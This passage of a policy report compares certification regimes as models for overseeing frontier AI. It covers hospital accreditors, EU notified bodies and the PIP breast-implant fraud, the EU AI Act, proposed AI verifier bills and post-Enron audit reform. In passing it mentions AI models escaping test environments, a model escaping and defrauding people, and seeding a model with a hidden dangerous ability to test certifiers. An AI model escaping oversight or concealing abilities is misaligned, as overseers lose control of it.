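CMS proposed limits on accreditors' conflicts of interest in February 2024 and finalized a version of them in June 2026, effective June 16, 2027. An accreditor may not sell consulting to a hospital before its first inspection or in the 12 months before a repeat one, and it may not charge for advice on a complaint it must investigate. It may still sell advice during the first two years of the three-year cycle, offer general education at any time and advise hospitals it does not accredit. An accreditor's owners, surveyors and other employees may not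 take part in inspecting a facility in which they or their close relatives have an interest.

Some accreditors argued that Congress never gave CMS power over their business practices. CMS disagreed. An AI statute could avoid a similar dispute by explicitly giving the supervisor that power.

The limits are rather weak. A hospital that buys advice from its accreditor in its second year is still a valuable customer when the accreditor judges it in the third. A complete ban would do hospitals little harm, because independent consultants and rival accreditors sell the same help. CMS makes this point when it defends its limits. ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) tells clients that the rule will have little effect on them and contains very little that CMS had not already told accreditors. ACHC has an interest in reassuring its clients, but it may well be right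 about consulting.

Even if accreditors were completely banned from consulting for the hospitals they accredit, they would still collect accreditation fees from them. CMS acknowledges that an accreditor's business model is "geared toward retention" of the facilities it accredits. It also notes that an accreditor's board members are often senior executives of hospitals it inspects.

### The Commission cuts its own requirements

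Accreditors may ask more of hospitals than Medicare does, and for decades the Joint Commission presented its extra requirements as a reason to choose it. In 2025 it announced that it would remove 714 requirements, roughly half the total, from its hospital program starting in January 2026, saying this would let hospitals concentrate on what matters most for patients. CMS is moving accreditors in the same direction, since the 2026 rule requires them to adopt the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum.

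Lam's results give the Commission a reasonable defense against critics who could say that the largest accreditor made the cut to become cheaper and easier to satisfy as rivals take its customers. If its longer list of requirements had been saving lives, the hospitals it accredits should have done better than those accredited by its rivals, and they did not.

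## How EU notified bodies certify products

Each of the EU's 27 member states designates and monitors its own notified bodies, and a certificate from any of these bodies allows a product to be sold in all 27. By contrast, a single agency, CMS, decides which accreditors may inspect hospitals for Medicare.

### From a general requirement to a CE mark

Until the 1980s, European governments tried to agree on detailed technical rules for one product after another, and some rules took a decade. In 1985 they decided that EU law would state only "essential requirements", such as that an implant's materials must be compatible with human tissue, and that private standards organizations would supply the technical detail. The largest of these organizations is the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). A manufacturer can ignore their standards and prove safety another way, but the law presumes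 that a product built to the official standard complies.

For most products, the manufacturer declares that it has met EU requirements and applies the CE mark. Riskier products, such as pacemakers, also need a certificate from a notified body. To designate a notified body, a national authority checks that it is competent, independent and insured, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which is where the name comes from.

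An Irish pacemaker company can hire a German notified body, and Spain cannot insist on a second certificate. The safety of Spanish patients therefore depends partly on how well German officials supervise German certifiers. Manufacturers can look for a lenient supervisor as well as a lenient certifier, and if a country supervises strictly, its certifiers may simply lose clients to certifiers abroad.

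### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland approved

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. About 300,000 women in 65 countries are thought to have received faulty ones, according to The Local.

In October 1997 TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file for PIP's silicone implant and approved it in March 2004. The file named a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil. But since late 2002 PIP had been filling many implants with an industrial silicone seven times cheaper than the medical kind, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*.

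TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). TÜV never had the implants inspected. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming, and the company deleted the gel purchases from its database.

PIP did not falsify its records of buying NuSil gel, however. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004. PIP made about 20,000 silicone implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors visited that November, and later told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

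The fraud came out because implants were rupturing unusually often. The French regulator, now called ANSM, inspected the factory on March 16 and 17, 2010, and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and in 2013 a Marseille court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other executives of fraud.

TÜV has always maintained that its job was to check the manufacturing process, not the implants. In the French courts it added that an auditor could find the missing gel only by picking NuSil orders out of those for many other materials and comparing them with production and stocks, which there was reason to do only if something already looked wrong. It also pointed out that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other companies' between 2002 and 2007, at around 0.04%. The rupture argument is fair, because the fraud did not show up in the accident figures for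 years. The argument about orders is much weaker, because it is easy to notice that a company has bought no gel for a year.

The outside audits in Google's plan for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization would at first have a similar gap, because they would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework but would not necessarily test the model.

### What a certifier owes to patients

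Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected the claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what medical device law required of a notified body.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left each country to decide when patients could sue them. A German court finally rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, because the courts there had found no warning signs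 that TÜV should have acted on. In 2020 the same court accepted, in a case brought by a health insurer, that a careless notified body could owe patients damages.

The weakness of the *Schmitt* rule is that a certifier that checks very little will seldom find the evidence that would oblige it to check more. The French courts avoided this problem by finding the evidence in purchasing records that TÜV's auditors said they had checked. The German case proceeded on the basis that TÜV had never inspected business records. That difference probably explains much of why the two countries reached opposite results on the same certifier and fraud.

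Even within France, the courts disagreed for a decade:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable to about 1,700 women and several distributors |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No fault by TÜV; women told to repay interim awards |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable in a second case, with about 20,000 claimants |
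| October 2018 | Highest civil court | 2015 ruling quashed; new trial in Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Ruling in TÜV's favor |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | 2017 finding of liability upheld |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV partly liable; many claims rejected |
| May 2023 | Highest civil court | Liability confirmed; damages sent back for a new decision |

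In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) accepted 13,456 claims, found another 6,205 inadmissible and ordered interim payments of €3,000 each. Two years later, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but struck down the order on damages. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it at the November 2004 audit. The Cour de cassation sent the question of which implants TÜV is liable for to the appeal court in Lyon. Women who received their implants before the audit may therefore get nothing from TÜV.

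The awards have varied widely. In January 2023 the Toulon court gave 7,000 more claimants €2,500 each, according to La Nación's *Tribunal francés condena a indemizar a otras 7.000 demandantes por prótesis PIP*. A month later the appeal court in Aix awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). A lawyer for the victims, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, calculated in 2018 that €15,000 for each of 400,000 patients would total €6 billion. That was about three times TÜV Rheinland's annual revenue, so the company might not be able to pay every patient in full even if they all won.

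### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested whether other notified bodies were stricter. They invented a Chinese manufacturer and a metal hip implant, with specifications close to those of a real implant that its maker had recalled in 2010 for shedding metal into patients' bodies. They approached notified bodies, posing as a prospective client. One in Slovakia was willing to approve the hip despite the flaws in its file.

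The reporters looked for lenient notified bodies, so we cannot tell from their investigation how common leniency was. But a manufacturer needs only one lenient body to sell throughout the EU, so the lowest standard matters more than the average.

The problem came up again in November 2018, when a consortium of 250 journalists from 59 European outlets (Wery, *Scandale des implants*, 2018) began publishing an investigation of medical implants. One of the journalists, a Dutch television reporter, had presented the netting from a bag of mandarins as a mesh for pelvic surgery and received encouraging replies from notified bodies.

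### How the EU tightened the rules

The European Commission started with quick measures. In September 2013 it recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits, and it began sending experts to help member states assess the bodies they supervised. It justified giving practical instructions by citing "the absence of established practice for unannounced audits", twenty years after the EU had passed a directive allowing them.

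A much broader law, the Medical Device Regulation, followed in 2017. Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, noted that it had taken five years. Several of its rules respond directly to PIP and the fake hip:

- Before a country can designate a notified body, a joint team assesses it. The team normally has one expert from the Commission and two from other member states.
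- The notified body must visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years, and test a sample. This is in addition to yearly audits.
- For the highest-risk devices, auditors must check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material a company buys matches the number of devices it makes.
- The same lead auditor may not audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
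- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same approval, and it must disclose earlier applications that failed or that it withdrew.
- For certain high-risk devices, including many implants, a panel of independent experts can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

The check on materials would have caught PIP in 2004. Joint assessment deals with the Slovak problem, since a lenient national authority can no longer approve a certifier alone. The expert panels have limited power because a notified body can reject a panel's opinion as long as it explains why. Surprise visits are also infrequent, at one every five years, whereas UL visits most appliance factories at least four times a year.

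Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, and payment by the client remains the main suspicion about this kind of certification.

### The shortage that followed

Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the PIP scandal broke. The number fell below 60 before the new regulation took effect. Some bodies merged or left for commercial reasons, while others lost all or part of their designation after the joint assessments began. Those lost designations suggest national authorities had been designating weak certifiers. Every remaining body then had to apply again under the 2017 rules, and only about 20 had succeeded by May 2021, when those rules began to apply. The number designated under the 2017 rules passed 50 in 2025.

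The regulation also required more evidence for each device, including devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Nearly 23,000 certificates from the old system were still valid, and most would expire by May 2024. A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months, which the industry said was roughly twice as long as before. Pediatric heart specialists warned that companies were withdrawing catheters for newborns because the small market did not justify the cost of recertification.

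The EU had already postponed the whole regulation from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic. It responded in March 2023 by extending the deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, provided the manufacturer applied to a notified body by May 2024. Some devices approved under the discredited system could therefore stay on sale for 18 years after the PIP fraud came out.

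In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead. Small companies would pay lower fees. The proposal would also apparently allow unannounced audits only when there is a specific reason for one, which would bring back some of the circularity of *Schmitt*. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to these changes before they can become law.

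The EU was right to tighten supervision despite the delays, because the old certifiers had failed to do their job properly. Its mistake was to raise the standard for certifiers and increase their workload at the same time. An AI law that required certification from a fixed date could run into the same problem. Legislators would then have to choose between blocking products and postponing the safeguard, a choice the EU already faces with its own AI law.

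### Which AI systems need a notified body

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies the product-safety model to what it calls high-risk AI systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as elevators, and stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants. Notified bodies will assess only some of them.

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
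| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The developer, if it fully follows official standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside certification | The notified body for that product | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The developer, subject to checks by the Commission | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

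A company whose software rejects job applicants can thus certify that software itself, even though the Act classifies it as high-risk. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for limiting outside certification: professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and these systems pose different kinds of risk. It describes the limit as suitable "at least in an initial phase", which leaves room to expand outside certification later. A public authority replaces the notified body for face recognition that police or immigration authorities will use.

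Where a notified body is involved, it can examine the training data and ask for more tests or run them itself. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned and documented the change in the first one. This exception helps with certifying products that their makers keep updating, but it doesn't cover changes that no one foresaw.

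Notified bodies are easier to designate under the AI Act than under the EU's medical device rules. A national authority checks an applicant's competence and independence, often by relying on a certificate from the country's accreditation agency, and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has such a certificate and two months if it doesn't. The Commission can investigate a body later if it doubts the body's competence. The Act omits one of the main reforms the EU made after the PIP breast implant scandal, which required a joint team to assess a body before designation.

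Member states had designated few if any bodies under the AI Act by the summer of 2026. Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law only in July, almost a year after the deadline for member states to name their authorities. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband welcomed the law's plan for one market regulator and urged the government to build it up quickly. The association represents TÜV Rheinland and the other TÜV companies, which stand to gain work from mandatory certification.

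The technical standards were also late, which made the shortage worse because a developer of biometric systems can avoid a notified body only if there are official standards to follow. The EU cited both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in a simplification package that took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates, which give stand-alone systems 16 more months and AI in products another year. Systems on the market before those dates generally don't have to meet the rules until their design changes significantly, so developers have some reason to launch early.

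### Why general-purpose models go to the AI Office

The AI Act treats general-purpose models like GPT and Claude separately from the products built on them. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, and notified bodies have no role. Developers must document these models. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Thomas's plan.

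The preamble justifies this choice by citing the benefits of centralized expertise at EU level. It also distinguishes a model, which can perform many tasks and end up in many products, from a finished system with a particular use. Both reasons make sense. Twenty-seven national authorities could hardly all hire people able to test a frontier model, and notified bodies would face the same problem of intended use that UL faces with its AI certificate. Making the Commission the only supervisor also prevents developers from seeking out a lenient member state, an advantage the preamble does not mention.

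The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also evaluate a model before its release. But unlike a pacemaker company, which must wait for its certificate, a developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval to release a model.

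Staffing is the AI Office's obvious weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Unlike OSHA, which leaves testing to private laboratories, the office may have to test models itself. The simplification package also expanded its enforcement role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes.

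The Act does let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Private experts could therefore still do much of the testing, but the regulator, not the developer, would choose them. PIP, by contrast, chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body and could have replaced it with another.

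## The case for several competing certifiers under government licence

Supporters of competing certifiers for AI accept that developers could switch certifiers, as PIP could have done, but they think a single body would be worse. They rely on government licensing to limit the damage from switching, because a lenient certifier can lose its license.

The best argument for competing certifiers is that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model well. A single body would probably settle on one method and then overlook the same dangers in every model. Several certifiers could try different methods, and the supervisor could compare their results. Competition also forces certifiers to keep their prices down and gives them a reason to drop useless requirements. If the industry captured one certifier, the others might stay independent. The supervisor could also dismiss a bad certifier, as OSHA did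 with Applied Research Laboratories, whereas the SEC has no replacement for FINRA.

The argument that competing certifiers would use different methods is weaker if each developer hires only one, because each model then goes through only one set of tests, and a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. To get the full benefit of different methods, a second certifier would have to test the same model or at least check the first one's work.

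### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed the general idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate, and each private regulator would work out its own way to keep its clients within that limit. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce new methods of regulation, including ones that use AI.

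To guard against leniency, the government sets the outcome, and private regulators compete on how cheaply they achieve it. A regulator whose clients have too many accidents loses its licence.

Judging certifiers by outcomes works well for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose each client of a good certifier has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each client of a bad certifier has a 5% chance. If each certifier has two clients for three years, the good one has a 94% chance of a clean record and the bad one a 74% chance. A supervisor that looked only at outcomes could hardly tell them apart. It would have to count smaller incidents, such as models escaping their test environments, and hope that these predict the large ones.

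### Legal protection as the reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a government commission that licenses private bodies. Each body would publish standards for safety and security, certify developers that meet them and audit those developers once a year. Ball designed the plan so that states could adopt it too, and California's SB 813 was a bill of this kind.

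In return, certified developers would get protection from tort suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection. All developers would remain liable for their own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people.

Ball's main safeguard against leniency is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a certifier's license for negligence, all the developers that certifier approved lose their protection from lawsuits. If one client of a lenient certifier causes a major harm, the others could therefore lose that protection even if they had done nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their stakes in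 AI companies and limiting how many staff may come from the industry.

Collective punishment is clever, but it would probably work only for disasters. Ball calls it a "blunt instrument", and told a reader of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that revoking a license would have such serious consequences for the state that the harm would have to be quite bad. So a certifier could overlook lesser failings for years without much risk. If the certifier had only one client, there would be no other developers to punish.

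The reward for joining, protection from lawsuits, may also be too weak. Ball argues in the same discussion that lawsuits do little to prevent catastrophes, because a catastrophe would bankrupt most developers anyway and companies tend to ignore risks that large. If so, protection from lawsuits over catastrophes gives developers little reason to join. They would join mainly to avoid suits over smaller harms, and a developer that did not fear those suits could stay out and release whatever it liked.

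Ball is open to weaker protection. For damage above, say, $500 million, the law could merely presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and victims could try to prove otherwise. This would give developers more reason to prevent the worst harms, but less reason to join.

### A separate body for each risk

In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed splitting the work by type of risk. One private body might test models for cyber risks under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another might test for biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. Each agency already knows its field, so it should be better at spotting a weak test than a new all-purpose AI regulator would be.

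The plan is a response to the SEC's growing control over FINRA. Cato expects government control to grow in the same way over any AI body with the power to write standards, investigate, judge and punish. The plan would therefore leave testing and auditing to private bodies. A federal agency would make decisions such as blocking a model, or at least promptly review a private body's decisions of this kind before they took effect.

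Cato's proposal includes several safeguards against lenient certifiers. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all certifiers and decide which models count as frontier models. The certifiers would audit one another, and public performance measures would show which were too permissive. Cross-audits are the most useful safeguard because a second set of experts would examine the same evidence.

Cato is less clear about how much competition there would be. If there is one body for each risk, each is a small monopoly, and a frontier developer has to satisfy all of them. Cato mentions competing bodies within a field but doesn't explain how a developer would choose between them. It is also unclear which body would handle the risk that a model escapes human control. Cato begins with recent cases of models breaking out of test environments, but no existing agency specializes in that risk. The cyber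 body would cover part of it, since a model might use its hacking skills to escape, but would not be responsible for all of it.

### Who may audit under two federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would put much of Hadfield and Clark's plan into law. It uses Thomas's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, then sorts the larger developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

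A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no license.

A "very large" developer is one that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must hire a licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, in addition to having the yearly audit. The verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot negotiate over a draft that officials have never seen. Developers must publish the reports with sensitive details removed, which is much better than keeping audits confidential, as Google's plan would.

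To get a license, a verifier proposes its own tests and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every part of the plan adequate. The bill's forerunner, the Great American AI Act, gave this job to the director of CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the verifier has approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier unsure whether something is a problem would therefore be safer recording it.

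Two features weaken that incentive. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could disagree widely about that. Section 5, which sets out the verifiers' duties, also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, although Commerce could perhaps restrict this by regulation.

The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers immune from suits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless a victim can show willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection like this, few companies would take the work, since one mistake could cost more than they own. But immunity removes an incentive that UL has, the risk of being sued for careless work, so the threat of losing a license matters more.

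The duty to hire a verifier would start a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. This avoids the EU's mistake of setting a deadline before there were enough notified bodies. It would also let an administration that opposed the law delay the duty by licensing nobody.

Anthropic's bill does not include licensing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they assess, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators would certify their own competence and that Commerce could never set standards for them.

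| | FRONTIER: yearly audit | FRONTIER: verifier | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | None | From Commerce | None; registration only |
| What it assesses | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Whether safeguards are adequate | Catastrophic risk from models and practices |
| Can Commerce set standards for it? | No specific power | Yes | No |
| Must it report imminent catastrophic risk? | No specific duty | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

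Anthropic would thus let unlicensed evaluators make the kind of judgment for which the FRONTIER Act requires a license. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicts that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That seems right, and economists have found similar pressure in vehicle emissions testing. Clark's paper relied on government licensing to prevent such competition, but Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, left licensing out of its proposal.

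One serious argument for leaving out licensing is that a government could license only evaluators hostile to a developer it disliked. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of an unpredictable administration. But Congress could reduce that danger without letting evaluators vouch for themselves, by publishing the criteria for a license and letting rejected applicants go to court.

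State law would not fill the gap, because both bills would override state rules on outside evaluation of frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms this for the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could then raise the standard. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company would revise the text to make clear that states keep an important role in setting evaluator standards. This would help, but an evaluator might then face different standards in different states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, calls for a "qualified" evaluator, and a federal definition of that word would be simpler.

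Neither text is close to becoming law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft in October. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a different bill, which sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

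### The cost of checking several certifiers

Supporters of a single certifier can object that a supervisor cannot tell which of several certifiers is lenient without repeating some of their tests. Medicare could do this with a sample of about 3% of accredited hospitals. But if five developers each released four important models a year, 3% would be less than one model, so the supervisor would have to retest a large share of the models to identify a lenient certifier.

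Supervisors have cheaper ways to check certifiers than repeating all their assessments. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and another verifier could apparently carry it out. But rivals that expect to audit each other might be lenient. A better method would be to give every certifier the same model with a dangerous ability hidden in it and see which ones find it. US clinical laboratories already take similar tests, using samples whose contents the examiner knows.

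The other objection is that a certifier with only one or two clients exerts no peer pressure, whereas in an industry-wide SRO, developers that follow the rules have a reason to complain about those that don't. This is true, but NASD had thousands of members, and its dealers together kept bid-ask spreads wide for years. Peers may ignore a rule that costs them money even if they enforce one that protects their reputation.

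### Can five clients support three certifiers?

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the act covers only a "handful of companies". Each certifier would need experts in biology, cybersecurity and AI, as well as secure computers, even if it had only one client.

As an illustration, with invented costs, suppose each certifier employs 40 specialists at $1 million a year, which is Thomas's figure for a good AI engineer, and spends another $20 million on computing and security. Its fixed costs are then $60 million a year. Each client adds $10 million of work. The average yearly cost per developer, in millions of dollars, is 10 + 60 × (number of certifiers ÷ number of developers):

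| Certifiers | With 5 developers | With 10 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22 million | $16 million |
| 2 | $34 million | $22 million |
| 3 | $46 million | $28 million |
| 5 | $70 million | $40 million |

Developers could afford any of these. A company that only just qualified as "very large" would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even $70 million would be roughly 2% of that. Competition would raise the cost of certification here, because each new certifier duplicates the same fixed costs, but money would not be the main obstacle.

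Finding the staff would be harder. Three certifiers would need 120 specialists, while the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people in August.

Having so few clients would also give each one a lot of power over its certifier. A certifier with two clients would have to charge each of them $40 million to cover its costs. If one left, the certifier would lose $40 million in income but save only $10 million in work. The $30 million shortfall would equal the cost of 30 of its 40 specialists. The certifier would therefore find it very hard to fail a client's model, whatever its licence required.

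More clients would help, and certifiers could find them among smaller developers and companies that build products on frontier models, though that work would need somewhat different skills. Certifiers could also cut their fixed costs by sharing a specialist laboratory, since the FRONTIER Act lets verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment. But if they all used the same biology laboratory, they would all miss whatever it missed.

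## How auditors lost the right to supervise themselves after Enron

An audit firm examines a company's yearly accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are accurate. Companies on US stock exchanges choose and pay their audit firms, much as AI developers would choose and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. For 25 years, audit firms supervised one another. Congress ended that in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, both clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen.

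### Firms reviewing firms

In 1977, after a wave of corporate bribery and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether the government should regulate auditors. The profession offered to regulate itself instead. Its association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which already wrote auditing standards, created a section for firms with publicly listed clients. About 1,200 firms had joined by 2001. Every three years, each member had to hire another firm to review its procedures, which was called peer review.

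Discipline was weak. According to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), volunteers from the institute's own membership ran the section's committees and had no power to subpoena records or witnesses. The committee that investigated alleged audit failures usually could not see the firm's working papers. Individual cases waited until lawsuits ended, which could take years. The section could expel a firm, but the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) lists only one expulsion, that of Harold Y. Spector, CPA, a firm that had failed its peer review and not taken the steps it promised.

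The Public Oversight Board was supposed to represent the public. Its five members came mostly from business and government, and audit firms funded it through their dues. It could criticize the system but could not punish anyone. Its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, had run GAO for 15 years and had earlier been a partner at Andersen.

John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, warned Congress in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching". Bowsher told the Senate in 2002 that the early reviews had brought major improvements, but he agreed that Burton's warning had come true. Both points are plausible, because a rival firm knows what good procedures look like but may be lenient when another rival will soon review its own.

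Before Enron failed, SEC staff had drafted a report that criticized peer reviews of the five largest firms. According to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which cites the Wall Street Journal, the staff found that reviewers often noticed major mistakes but left them out of their final assessments. Work on the report stopped after Harvey Pitt became SEC chairman in August 2001. Pitt had been a lawyer for all five firms and the institute, but there is no evidence that he canceled the report.

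### A clean review of Arthur Andersen

In November 2001 Enron announced that it would restate its accounts for the previous four years. Deloitte was less than a week from presenting the results of its peer review of Andersen, and it extended the review in response. It examined other audits by Andersen's Houston office, which had led the Enron audit, and checked Andersen's policies on special purpose entities, the separate companies Enron had used to keep debt off its books.

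Deloitte's peer review of Andersen did not examine the Enron audits, because peer reviews normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report at the end of the year, a few weeks after Enron filed for bankruptcy. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result.

The exclusion was probably made for legal reasons, since the profession's investigations had no confidentiality protection and plaintiffs might have obtained the reviewers' notes. But it meant reviewers skipped the audits most likely to be bad. A clean report also covered only a firm's procedures and gave no assurance about any particular audit. TÜV Rheinland's certificates for PIP had the same limitation.

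Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had shredded Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, when its clients were already leaving. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Ten days after the 2002 verdict, WorldCom disclosed that it had hidden $3.8 billion of expenses.

### The Oversight Board loses its funding and quits

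The Public Oversight Board had already learned how little power it had. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant asked it to check whether audit firms were obeying the independence rules, which include a ban on auditors owning shares in their clients. Weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had found more than 8,000 violations. On May 3, 2000, the institute's section told the Board that it would not pay for the reviews, so the Board had to stop. Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense, called it the worst incident in his 17 years on the Board.

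The SEC and the five largest firms then agreed that the Board would do narrower reviews. The Board asked the firms for documents in July 2001 and still did not have them in January 2002. In the meantime, a new charter had given the Board more responsibilities but capped its initial budget at $5.2 million.

On January 17, 2002, Pitt announced a plan for a new private regulator, which he had worked out with the institute and the five firms without consulting the Board. Three days later, the Board's members voted unanimously to dissolve it, and they told Pitt that they "had no other recourse" (Public Oversight Board, 2002). The Board closed on May 1, after advising Congress to create an independent regulator funded by listed companies, so that the profession could not withhold funding again.

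The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in September 2026 could have the same weakness. If the three founders pay for it voluntarily, any of them could refuse to fund an investigation it disliked.

### What Congress put in its place

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five full-time members and approves its budget and standards. Exactly two members must be current or former certified public accountants, and no member may take pay from an audit firm apart from a fixed pension. Listed companies pay most of its costs in proportion to their market value, and brokerages have also contributed since 2010. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, so they can no longer cut off their supervisor's funding.

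The PCAOB has four main powers:

- **Registration.** A firm must register before it can audit a listed company or a brokerage, even if the firm is foreign.
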